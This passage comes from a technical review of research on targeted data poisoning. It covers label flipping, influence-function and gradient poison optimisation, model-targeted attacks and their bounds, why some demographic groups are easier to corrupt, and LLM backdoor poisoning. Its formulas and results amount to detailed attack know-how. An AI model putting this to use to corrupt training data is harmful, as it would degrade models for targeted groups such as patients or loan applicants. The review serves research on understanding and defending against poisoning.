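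Jagielski and colleagues report that reversals never occurred when the loss function was convex, as it is when only the last layer of VGG-16 is trained. With a convex loss, training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The absence of reversals in these cases supports their view that unpredictable training causes them, though small test groups probably magnify them.

The results for an attacker who clusters with the wrong architecture are harder to explain. The loss of about 16 points in the worst five groups barely changed when Jagielski and colleagues quadrupled the poison, even though the model presumably still classified most of each group correctly. Some of this loss may not come from the poison. To measure how much accuracy the worst five groups can lose without an attack, one could retrain VGG-16 several times on clean data and rank the clusters by how much their accuracy changed.

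### Where the lost accuracy comes from

Jagielski and colleagues say the attack leaves accuracy outside the group similar to the clean model's. The formula for overall error implies a larger loss there than they describe, as it did for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. In the table below, γ is the average size of the worst five groups divided by the size of the training set, and α is 1. All figures are percentage points of overall accuracy.

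| Data and model | Lost inside the group | Lost outside the group | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.16 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, all of VGG-16 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| UTKFace, last layer of VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| UTKFace, all of VGG-16 | 0.21 | 2.88 | 3.09 |
| IMDB, last block of BERT | 0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| IMDB, all of BERT | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

In every case where accuracy fell, errors outside the target group account for at least about three quarters of the drop. On the fully trained UTKFace model, they account for 93%. A typical target group there has about 33 of the 6,054 test faces, and the attack causes errors on about 13 of them, while errors on the other faces rise by about 175. Each person in the group is still far more likely to be affected than someone outside it.

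It would be surprising if 38 mislabelled faces among 7,000 directly caused 175 errors on people who don't resemble them. Ordinary variation between training runs is a plausible alternative explanation. The ranking could also exaggerate the effect, because a run that happened to go badly would have more errors both inside and outside the group, and would be more likely to rank among the worst five.

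If the accuracy losses outside the group are mostly due to chance, the attack is as precise as Jagielski and colleagues suggest, and a developer used to such variation would have little reason to suspect poisoning. If the poison causes them, the attack is less selective than the damage to the group implies. In either case, the visible drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the attack harmed the group.

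### What the errors mean for the people in the group

Results for demographic groups can look worse as error rates than as losses of accuracy. For example, when the model's accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%, its error rate on them almost tripled, from 8.6% to 23.3%.

Label flipping pushes the model towards giving a group a label that few of its members should have. Most people in the Adult dataset earn less than $50,000, so the poisoned records of Black women with a high school education were probably labeled as high earners. The model's new errors would then mostly overestimate these women's incomes, as happened in the 2019 experiment with white men who had little education.

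To make a bank refuse loans to these women, an attacker would have to use the opposite label, "low income". That label is already correct for most of them, so the poison could create new errors only on the high earners. If 8% of the group earned over $50,000, misclassifying every high earner would cause at most 8 percentage points of target damage. The attack with the highest target damage may therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants to deny a group something valuable.

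Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of pneumonia cases that the model misses. They relabel only sick patients as healthy, since a missed case is the harm an attacker would want to cause. Models poisoned against women also performed worse on women than on men in two other X-ray collections, so the damage wasn't limited to images from the original source.

Even this measure can look normal during an attack. After Kulkarni and colleagues relabelled half of the pneumonia cases in patients under 20, the model's rate of missed cases in that age group was still about 4 points lower than its overall rate. It rose above the overall rate only when they relabelled three quarters of the cases.

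## Optimising the poisoned points

Label flipping leaves the inputs unchanged. An attacker who can also alter images or make up records from scratch has many more possible poisons, and some of them may move the model much further than a real member of the group with a flipped label would. Finding them is hard because the value of a poisoned point depends on the model trained on it, and retraining after every small change to every pixel would take far too long.

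Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to estimate how changing a poisoned point would affect the trained model, without retraining it. The other is to choose a corrupted model in advance and then look for points that lead to it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a training point affects the loss on another input. Koh and Liang used them in their attack on photographs of a dog. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to statistics in the 1970s.

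Picture the training loss as a bowl with the trained model at the bottom. Adding a poisoned point tilts the bowl slightly, and the lowest point moves. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned point, which gives the direction and strength of the tilt. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. With n clean training points:

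Shift in the parameters ≈ −(1/n) × H⁻¹ g_p

If g_T is the gradient of the loss on a target input with its correct label, the loss on that input changes by:

Change in target loss ≈ −(1/n) × g_T · H⁻¹ g_p

The attacker wants this number to be large and positive. Differentiating it with respect to the poisoned input x, and dropping the constant, gives the direction in which to change the pixels:

Direction for x = −g_Tᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓg_p

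The target gradient g_T gives the parameter changes that would worsen the model's performance on the target. The mixed derivative ∇ₓg_p gives how changing each pixel of the poisoned image would change the image's effect on the parameters. The attacker combines the two to get a direction, moves the image a small step in that direction, recomputes everything and repeats.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the clean data limits the poison's effect on the parameters. A little poison moves the parameters a long way in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, but the correct labels prevent large changes where that loss rises steeply. The formula therefore gives more weight to damage that the rest of the training set does little to counteract.

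Jagielski and colleagues extended the method from single targets to groups. The natural way is to replace g_T with the average gradient over members of the group in the auxiliary data. The rest of the formula stays the same, and a larger sample of members adds little computation, because the attacker still multiplies the inverse Hessian by a single averaged vector. Averaging also makes the poison more likely to work on members the attacker has never seen.

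The step that uses the Hessian takes up most of the attack's running time, even with the iterative solvers Koh and Liang used, which never build the whole matrix. The last layer of the face classifier has about 8,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 64 million entries. The Hessian for all 134 million parameters of VGG-16 would have about 18 quadrillion.

### Assuming a single training step

To avoid the Hessian, Jagielski and colleagues devised a cheaper method that they call gradient optimisation. It assumes that the victim starts from a clean model and takes one training step on n clean and k poisoned points, with learning rate η:

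θ_new = θ_old − η/(n + k) × (sum of clean gradients + sum of poisoned gradients)

The attacker controls only the second sum. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on a sample of group members that carry the label the attacker wants. For a small step, the poison changes this loss by −η/(n + k) times the dot product of g_A with the poisoned gradients. To make the loss fall as far as possible, the attacker maximises:

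Alignment = g_A · (sum of poisoned gradients)

Training on the poison then pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the whole group with wrong labels.

g_A must be computed with the attacker's labels. Jagielski and colleagues describe the aim as raising the loss on the target data, which suggests using the correct labels, but with those labels the objective they print would produce poison that acts like correctly labelled members of the group and improves the model.

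Apart from this choice of labels, the method is the influence attack with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. With two classes, the gradients for an input's right and wrong labels point in opposite directions, so using the wrong label replaces the minus sign in the influence formula. But the gradients differ in length. If the clean model gives a face's correct label a probability of 99%, the gradient for the wrong label is 99 times as long as the one for the correct label. The attacker's labels therefore give more weight to the members that the clean model classifies most confidently.

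When only the last layer is trained, the alignment between a poisoned image and a group member contains the dot product of their features. This product also determines how far the damage from a flipped label spreads. The attacker can alter the poisoned image's pixels to increase the product, so that the image affects the group more strongly than a mislabelled real member would.

### Results on faces

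Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods only on images. They started from label-flipped UTKFace images and altered the pixels, for 50 steps with the gradient method and 250 with influence functions. The faces did not have to look natural as long as the pixel values stayed valid. The table gives the average target damage over ten chosen groups, in percentage points. The label-flipping figures are lower than those for the worst five groups because they cover all ten.

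| Layers trained | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Label flipping | 3.2 | 8.4 | 12.2 | – |
| Last layer | Gradient | 4.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 | about 40 seconds |
| Last layer | Influence | 23.8 | 38.6 | 35.2 | 5.4 hours |
| All layers | Label flipping | 13.4 | 23.5 | 31.8 | – |
| All layers | Gradient | 13.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 | about 55 seconds |
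| All layers | Influence | – | – | – | timed out |

On the last-layer model at α = 1, the gradient method did nearly twice as much damage as plain label flipping, and influence functions did more than twice as much as the gradient method. At α = 0.5, the influence attack did almost twice as much damage as plain flipping did with four times as much poison.

Some of the gap between the two optimised attacks may come from the number of steps. Running the gradient method for 250 steps would have taken only about three minutes, but the published comparison doesn't include such a run. It also doesn't report collateral damage for either method, so the optimised poison may have done more harm outside the group than flipped labels did.

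The damage from the influence attack fell slightly between α = 1 and α = 2, although Jagielski and colleagues say such reversals never occurred with a convex loss. The attack optimises a new set of images at each rate, so the larger set may have been less effective.

Optimising one set of poisoned points takes 5.4 hours, which is practical for a single attack, but trying 100 clusters before choosing one would take more than three weeks on the same hardware.

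On the fully trained model, altering the faces with the gradient method made them less harmful than flipping their labels alone. The influence attack didn't complete its first step within five minutes, and at that pace 250 steps would have taken more than 20 hours. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that both methods fail on larger models, but for influence functions this test shows only that they were too slow.

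The last-layer test was also unusually favourable to the attacker. The attacker's and victim's copies of VGG-16 had the same frozen layers, so an altered face produced exactly the same features in both. When the whole network trains, its features change, and pixel changes that worked on the attacker's copy may no longer work on the victim's. The network could also learn to treat the strange-looking altered faces as a separate kind of input, in which case the attack would have little effect on real members of the group.

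### Why the estimates fail on deep networks

Jagielski and colleagues attribute the failure to the known weakness of influence functions on deep models. They cite the 2020 paper *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, in which the estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50.

Part of the problem is that the formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. A large network has many equally good solutions, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal. *Studying Large Language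 Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used this remedy to apply the method to language models.

The remedy makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the effect of actually removing a training point and retraining. They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

- The formula describes what would happen if training resumed from the finished model. Retraining starts afresh and may end at a different solution.
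- The constant on the diagonal acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
- When training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from further training and not from the missing point.

The other two causes, treating a curved response as a straight line and solving the equations inexactly, mattered at least ten times less in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good at estimating how the model would change if it had to stay close to its present parameters and predictions, rather than how it would change if retrained. They suggest that these estimates can still help a poisoning attacker find promising points. But the attack succeeds only if it corrupts the model that the victim trains from the start, so the attacker can't ignore the difference.

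More recent work on language models also finds the estimates unreliable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For one construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, while a standard keyword search scored 100%.

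Sindlinger and colleagues also compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. Replacing it with the identity, as the gradient attack does, consistently performed worst. This fits the results on faces, although the experiment measured how well the methods explain a model and involved no poisoning. A low score doesn't mean the ranking was random, because many of the other sentences the methods ranked highly were also relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself".

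According to *Delta-Influence*, leading influence methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's abnormal behaviour to the data that caused it.

Even so, influence functions can produce working poison for some deep networks. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used them to compute small edits to existing training examples. They found that editing 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training data could work about as well as inserting explicit poison. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that this attack was reliable only on images, and that its effects faded with longer training on transformers and language models.

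An attacker with enough computing power can calculate the exact effect of each poisoned pixel on the final model instead of estimating it. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes how to do this by differentiating through the entire training run. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%), and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%.

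This required modifying the network so that small changes to the data had smooth effects, but the same images also lowered the accuracy of an unmodified network from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack targeted overall accuracy and assumed knowledge of the training set. An attacker could target a group instead by maximising the loss on its members, with a penalty for damage elsewhere. The attack's success suggests that poor gradient estimates, rather than optimisation itself, limited the earlier attacks on deep networks.

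### Aiming for a corrupted model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, takes the second approach. The attacker first constructs a target model θ* that misclassifies the group, and then builds the poisoned set one point at a time:

1. Train a model θ_t on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Among all possible inputs and labels, find the point on which the loss of θ_t exceeds the loss of θ* by the most.
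3. Add that point to the poison and repeat.

At each step, the attacker adds the point whose loss under the current model most exceeds its loss under the target model. The attacker can stop after a fixed number of points, when the current model's accuracy on the targeted group is low enough, or when this largest loss gap falls below a threshold. The gap serves as the distance between the two models because, when it is small, the current model does not do much worse than the target on any input.

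The attacker in this paper is much stronger than the one in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments. It knows the victim's exact training data, model type and training procedure. It can also add any valid input with any label, even if the result doesn't look like a real member of the group.

Suya and colleagues prove that the attack converges for convex models. Let J(θ) be a model's total loss on the n clean points plus nλR(θ), where R is a penalty on large parameters and λ is its weight. Let θ_c be the clean model, which minimises J. Then, for the best of the first T rounds:

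Largest loss gap ≤ (r(T) + J(θ*) − J(θ_c)) / (cT)

Here c is a positive constant that depends on the target model and the task. The term r(T) is the regret, a quantity from online learning, where a learner faces a sequence of losses and updates its model after each one. Regret measures how far the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model. In the proof, each poisoned point is one round of online learning. Under standard conditions on the loss and the penalty, regret grows only like log T, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem also requires that some training set could produce the target model. Suya and colleagues leave the penalty term out of the theorem in their main text but include it in the proof.

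They also prove a lower bound on the amount of poison. For any rival model θ that does better than the target on the clean data:

Poisoned points needed ≥ (J(θ*) − J(θ)) / (the most that one point can favour θ* over θ)

The denominator is the largest possible value of ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y) + λ(R(θ) − R(θ*)), where ℓ is the loss on a single point. Suppose the rival's total clean loss is 500 lower than the target's, and each poisoned point can add at most 2 more to the rival's total loss than to the target's. With fewer than 250 poisoned points, the rival still has the lower total loss, so training will not produce the target. Any rival gives a valid lower bound, so the attacker can use the highest one found among the models trained during the attack.

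### Results against the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues compared their method with the KKT attack, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018. The KKT attack also aims for a chosen model, but the attacker has to fix the number of poisoned points beforehand. It then searches for a poisoned set made up of copies of two points, one from each class.

The experiment used a version of the Adult dataset with equal numbers of high and low earners and 15,682 training records. The targets were the low earners in three clusters, all of whom the clean model classified correctly. The table shows the accuracy in each group after each attack, with both attacks using the same number of points. The models were a linear support vector machine (SVM) and logistic regression.

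| Model and cluster | Poisoned points | Lower bound | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after Suya and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, 0 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| SVM, 1 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| SVM, 2 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 20.3% | 0.3% |
| Logistic regression, 0 | 2,005 | – | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression, 1 | 1,630 | – | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Logistic regression, 2 | 2,428 | – | 60.2% | 0.6% |

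The KKT attack nearly failed on one of the logistic regression groups, where its optimisation problem is no longer convex. On the SVM, the difference between the two attacks was smaller than it appears from the table. With 80% of the poisoned points, the KKT attack reduced accuracy in the first cluster to 1.1%, compared with 2.7% for the newer attack, but adding more poisoned points made the KKT attack less effective.

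For the SVM, the new attack used 12% to 16% more points than the lower bound, so no method could have reached the same models with much less poison. The attacks were still large, adding poison equal to 10% to 15% of the clean training set, whereas Jagielski and colleagues usually added about 1% or less. An average cluster held about 780 records, so α was probably 2 or more.

Plain label flipping was also competitive. In a separate test, Suya and colleagues stopped their attack when accuracy in the group reached zero, then ran label flipping with the same number of poisoned points. Label flipping left accuracies of 2.8% to 31.4%. They suggest that optimisation had little room to improve on this because 53 of the 57 features in their version of Adult are binary.

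### The choice of target model

The lower bound applies to one particular target model, but many models misclassify the same group, and some take far fewer poisoned points to reach than others. Rose and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier on a two-dimensional dataset. They attacked one group twice, each time with a different target model that misclassified the whole group, and stopped when the poisoned model got half of the group wrong. One attack needed 87 poisoned points and the other needed 647.

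The target that needed fewer poisoned points had a lower loss on the clean training data. The other target also misclassified many points outside the subpopulation, which did not help the attacker. The algorithm's only information about the attacker's goal is the target model, so it also adds poisoned points to reproduce these unnecessary errors, and these must counteract the correctly labelled points. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, whose bound grows with J(θ*) − J(θ_c), the target's extra loss on the clean data.

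Suya and colleagues found a similar effect when they attacked overall accuracy on handwritten 1s and 7s. Their original method generated target models by flipping the labels of training points with a high loss on the clean model and training on several copies of them. Updating the model during this search produced a target with about the same accuracy but a clean loss of 3,233 instead of 4,941. The number of poisoned points needed to get equally close to the target fell from 5,810 to 2,432.

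Rose and colleagues therefore tried many target models for each group, with error rates on the group ranging from 50% to 100%. They ran the attack for each target, then ran it again with the resulting poisoned models as new targets. Finally, they made five attempts to succeed with fewer points using the KKT attack.

Across 12,317 groups in synthetic data and 2,736 in Adult, the smallest successful poisoned set always came from one of the first two stages, never from the KKT attack. The test tried the KKT attack at five sizes, evenly spaced between the lower bound and the number of points already used, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result is still strong evidence that the KKT attack is a poor way to estimate how few poisoned points a group requires.

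In most cases, the smallest successful set was close to the lowest bound for any of the target models. Rose and colleagues conclude that attackers can gain more by searching more widely for target models than by choosing points better. None of these bounds rules out an attack that needs far fewer points by using a target model nobody has tried.

### Model-targeted attacks on neural networks

The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the first attempt to attack one failed. Suya and colleagues used a small three-layer network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and treated all the 1s as the target group. Even when the poison was more than half the size of the clean dataset, accuracy on the group fell by less than 2 points. The loss gap shrank as intended, but the predictions hardly changed.

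They got the attack to work by simplifying the problem. The network trained on all the data at once instead of in random batches, and the attacker knew its initial weights. The algorithm also had to pick real images with a wrong label instead of inventing inputs, which made the attack a form of label flipping that selects the most useful examples. It beat random flipping by a wide margin. It still did better on average when the attacker didn't know the initial weights, but the results then varied greatly between runs. The attack remained unstable on convolutional networks.

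A later model-targeted attack, GradCancel, also performed poorly on a larger network. It first finds a model that performs badly, then searches for data that would make training converge to that model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,000 poisoned images, the attack using exact gradients cut accuracy by about 14 points, while GradCancel cut it by less than 1 point. The original GradCancel paper reported a larger drop, but according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, it did not restrict the poison to valid pixel values.

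## Why some groups are easier to corrupt than others

Jagielski and colleagues found that the same attack could ruin a model's accuracy on one group and barely affect its accuracy on another, but they did not investigate why. Rose and colleagues attacked thousands of groups to find the cause. They measured each group's attack difficulty, which is the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the whole clean training set, that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group.

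Rose and colleagues used only linear SVMs, and estimated how hard each group was to corrupt by running the model-targeted attack. They tested groups from the Adult census data and from 1,430 synthetic datasets, which had two features per point so the groups could be plotted. For the synthetic datasets, they varied the distance between the two classes and the share of points with random labels, and made ten versions of each combination. They excluded 9,591 synthetic groups and 1,602 census groups because the clean model already got at least half of the members wrong. That left 12,317 synthetic groups and 2,736 census groups to attack.

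Groups were easiest to attack where the classes overlapped, because many points lie close to the boundary there and a small shift in it changes their predicted class. In one such dataset, attacking the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrate took only 70 poisoned points against 2,000 clean ones, a ratio they call a difficulty of 3.5%. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the difficulty of the four illustrated groups ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%. Accurate models are harder to attack on average, but the difficulty also depends much more on which group the attacker chooses.

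Two of those four groups are similar in size and lie about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classifies both perfectly. Yet corrupting one took only half as much poison as corrupting the other.

### The loss difference

Rose and colleagues explain such gaps by asking how well a model can fit the clean data while failing on the group. Take all the models that misclassify at least half of the group, and pick the one with the lowest loss on the clean training data. Then:

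Loss difference = (clean-data loss of that model) − (clean-data loss of the clean model)

The difference is small if a model can fail on the group and still get nearly everything else right, and it grows with the number of other mistakes such a model has to make. Nobody can check every possible model, so Rose and colleagues used the best of the candidates they had generated for the attack.

The loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty in both the synthetic and the census data, but the group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not. Rose and colleagues tested each of these factors separately, so a combination of them might still predict difficulty.

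The lower bound from *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* shows why the loss difference matters. When the bound compares the target model with the clean model, the poisoned points have to make up for the loss difference, so the minimum number of points grows in proportion to it.

The correlation is probably partly circular, because Rose and colleagues calculated the loss difference from the same candidate models that their attack used as targets. A poor set of candidates would make a group look hard to attack and also inflate its loss difference. But the lower bound holds for every attack that only adds points, so a better method could not make a group with a truly large loss difference easy to corrupt.

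A group near the decision boundary is harder to corrupt when confidently classified neighbours surround it. Clean accuracy and clean loss don't account for these neighbours because they measure only how the model performs on the group itself, and the group's size doesn't account for them either.

### Similar groups, different difficulty

Calculating the loss difference requires training models that fail on the group. Rose and colleagues also looked for a simpler sign that a group is easy to corrupt. They used the census data, where every target group consisted of low earners who shared certain features. They defined a group's ambient positivity as the share of high earners among all the people with those features.

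Researchers compared groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training set and that the clean model classified perfectly. Groups with higher ambient positivity were easier to attack. Here, ambient positivity is the share of people with the group's features who are high earners. When that share is higher, switching the model's prediction from "low" to "high" adds fewer errors. Suppose 100 people share the features and the clean model labels them all as low earners. If 5 of them are high earners, switching everyone to "high" corrects 5 errors and creates 95, a net increase of 90. If 30 are high earners, the poison has to offset a net increase of only 40.

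Ambient positivity doesn't fully explain difficulty, which varied widely even among groups with an ambient positivity between 0.2 and 0.3. Rose and colleagues found two groups of women in clerical jobs who differed only in their recorded relationship status. The difficulty was 0.07 (roughly 1,100 poisoned records) for those listed as "not in family" and 0.02 (roughly 310) for those listed as "unmarried". The groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

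One possible reason is that a linear model gives each feature value a single weight, which applies to everyone who has that value. "Not in family" is the much more common status in the census data, so changing its weight would affect more people outside the group. Rose and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would have been hard to guess from the descriptions of the two groups alone which was more vulnerable.

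### Does group size matter?

Rose and colleagues found no strong link between a group's size and how hard it is to attack. But Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on Adult, online comments (CivilComments) and celebrity photographs (CelebA), and found that larger groups generally suffered more damage. At α = 2, for example, accuracy fell by an average of 48 points for a group of 314 comments and 79 points for a group of 5,541.

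These results seem to conflict because Rose and colleagues measure poison as a share of the whole dataset, while Gupta and colleagues fix the amount per group member. When the attacker adds points, a group's difficulty is its share of the dataset (γ) times the smallest ratio of poison points to group members (α) that succeeds.

If two groups both have a difficulty of 0.04 but make up 1% and 8% of the data, the attacker needs α = 4 for the smaller group and only α = 0.5 for the larger one. An attack at α = 2 would succeed on the larger group and probably fail on the smaller one. Larger groups therefore need less poison per member if the total needed doesn't depend on group size, and Gupta and colleagues did find that larger groups were easier to corrupt in this sense. If all groups had needed the same α, Rose and colleagues would have seen difficulty rise in proportion to size.

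Gupta and colleagues go further and suggest that attacks on small annotated groups are infeasible. Their experiments don't establish this, because their attacker could only relabel existing members. The smallest CelebA group has 226 training photographs, so at α = 2 the attacker has about 150 wrong labels. An attacker who could add points might use ten for every member, and the poison would equal only 1.4% of the dataset. Small groups are not always resistant, either. In the 2021 experiments, 29 mislabelled faces lowered accuracy on one cluster by 50 points, although the attacker had picked that group for being compact in the network's features.

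A small group may be an attractive target because an attacker needs little poisoned material to deliver a large dose per member. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises this concern about languages with little text online, where an attacker may more easily saturate the available text with poison.

The choice of damage score can also reverse the apparent effect of size. Kulkarni and colleagues used three scores to measure the damage from the same attacks on 17 groups of X-ray patients. Under two of the scores, smaller groups were much more vulnerable, with rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between size and vulnerability. Under the score they adopted, the correlation was +0.34, which was not statistically significant.

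All three scores compare the targeted group with the model's overall performance, which includes the group itself. If the group contains a share s of the pneumonia cases, the gap in missed cases is:

Group − overall = (1 − s) × (group − everyone else)

The measured gap between a group with half of the cases and other patients can therefore be only half of the real gap. This makes large groups look less vulnerable than they are, so the strong negative correlations are poor evidence that small groups are easier to attack.

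### Does model size matter?

Gupta and colleagues trained several models on each dataset to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. The table shows how much more the attacks damaged the largest model than the smallest, averaged across groups. The differences are relative, so 89% means nearly twice the damage.

| Dataset | Models | Extra damage, α = 1 | Extra damage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
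| Adult | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | BERT Tiny, Small and Medium, and DistilBERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 0% | 22% |

Gupta and colleagues argue that larger models are easier to mislead about one group at a time, likely because they depend more on the labels within each group. They illustrate this with points in two dimensions. When they poisoned one cluster, the boundary of a logistic regression model hardly moved, because correctly labelled clusters nearby kept the straight line in place. But a neural network with two layers of 300 nodes bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

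The gap between models was widest in mid-sized groups. On the 314 nontoxic comments about Buddhists, BERT Tiny lost 2 points of accuracy at α = 2 and BERT Medium lost 82. The test set should contain about 150 such comments, far too many for random selection of test comments to explain the gap. For the largest groups, the gap shrank to 2 points on comments and 1 point on photographs.

This pattern makes sense if a model has to recognise a group before it can learn a wrong rule for it. Perhaps every model could recognise the largest groups, only the bigger models could recognise the mid-sized ones, and none could recognise the smallest. Some groups fit this pattern less well. For example, the models differed by at most 22 points on 3,111 toxic comments about Black people.

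However, a larger model may lose more accuracy simply because it starts with more. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compare accuracy after the attack. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of 32 groups of comments, and the larger image model was less accurate than the smaller one on 6 of 8 groups of photographs. If each group were a fair coin toss, the larger model would be less accurate on at least this many groups about 6% of the time for comments and 14% for photographs. The effect is probably real, but it isn't consistent across groups.

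Pretraining is another possible cause. All four language models were pretrained on large amounts of text, and a better pretrained model may represent "comments about Buddhists" more distinctly, whatever its size. DistilBERT, the largest of the four, did not suffer the most damage on the Buddhist comments, so size alone did not determine vulnerability. It also went through a different pretraining procedure from the others.

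The 2021 experiments on film reviews provide a cleaner comparison because they used the same pretrained BERT throughout. The attack did far more damage when the victim trained the whole model than when the victim trained only the last block. This supports the idea that a model that can adapt more during training is more vulnerable, although the experiments varied the number of trainable parameters and not the size of the model.

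The evidence from photographs is the weakest. It rests on three networks, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use a different kind of block than ResNet-18, so they differ from it in more than size. Gupta and colleagues list nine groups, four with fewer than 600 training images and five with more than 3,300. None fall in between, where model size should matter most. On Adult, the models range from a linear one to neural networks, so some of the effect may come from the ability to draw a curved boundary rather than from size.

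*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a language model's sensitivity to randomly corrupted text also depended on how far training had progressed. Two models of different sizes may therefore differ in sensitivity because one is further along in training. When each model was trained for the length a standard rule sets for its size, larger models were still more sensitive.

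Flexible models can withstand poisoning better than simple ones when the wrong labels are scattered across the whole dataset. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments with this kind of poisoning. When 20% of the labels in a handwritten digit dataset were flipped, logistic regression lost 7 points of accuracy, while a random forest, which can fit much more complicated patterns, stayed comparatively stable. This is likely because scattered flips leave the correct label in the majority almost everywhere, so a model that fits local majorities still learns the correct labels. A group attack at α = 2 makes the wrong label the majority in one place, so the same model learns the wrong label there.

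Whether larger language models are easier to poison also depends on whether one measures the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changes as datasets grow. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that as few as 250 are enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually train on more text, so poisoning them takes a smaller share of the data but about the same number of documents. These attacks used triggers, so they don't show how model size affects attacks on natural groups.

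### Whether the model can tell the group apart

Two of the 2025 and 2026 studies of deep networks discussed here test how well a network can distinguish a group from everyone else. This is closely related to Rose and colleagues' loss difference, which none of the 2025 and 2026 studies calculates for groups. A network that can distinguish the group should be able to change its predictions for that group without making many mistakes elsewhere, which would keep the loss difference small. Both studies concern accidental mislabelling, but wrong labels affect training the same way whether or not anyone intended them.

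Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of a label y for an image x as a mixture over groups a:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

If the image clearly reveals the patient's group, p(a | x) is close to 1 for that group, and the model can learn a separate rule for it. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model has to apply the same mixture of rules to everyone. Suppose a quarter of the sick patients in one group are mislabeled "healthy", and that group contains half of all sick patients. A model that can't tell the groups apart learns from all the sick patients together, only an eighth of whom have wrong labels, and the effect is spread over both groups.

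They tested this in 11 combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute. The results were first published in 2023. For each combination, they trained a classifier to predict which group a patient belonged to and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They then relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, and compared ten disease models trained on these labels with ten trained on the originals. In the five combinations with an AUC below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, groups that were easier to identify lost more accuracy.

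All six combinations above 0.9 involved chest X-rays, and the other five involved photographs of skin or the eye. The X-ray collections are also much larger, which makes a small effect easier to detect. Separability may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided this problem by using one collection of mammograms throughout. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise dense breast tissue and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no network could tell apart. They then took one group at a time and relabelled 30% of its patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense.

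The model scores each image, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold to produce 10% false alarms on a validation set, using either correct or corrupted validation labels. The table shows the share of dense cases in the affected group that the model detected.

| Affected group | Share of images | Clean model | Poisoned, correct validation labels | Poisoned, corrupted validation labels |
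|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

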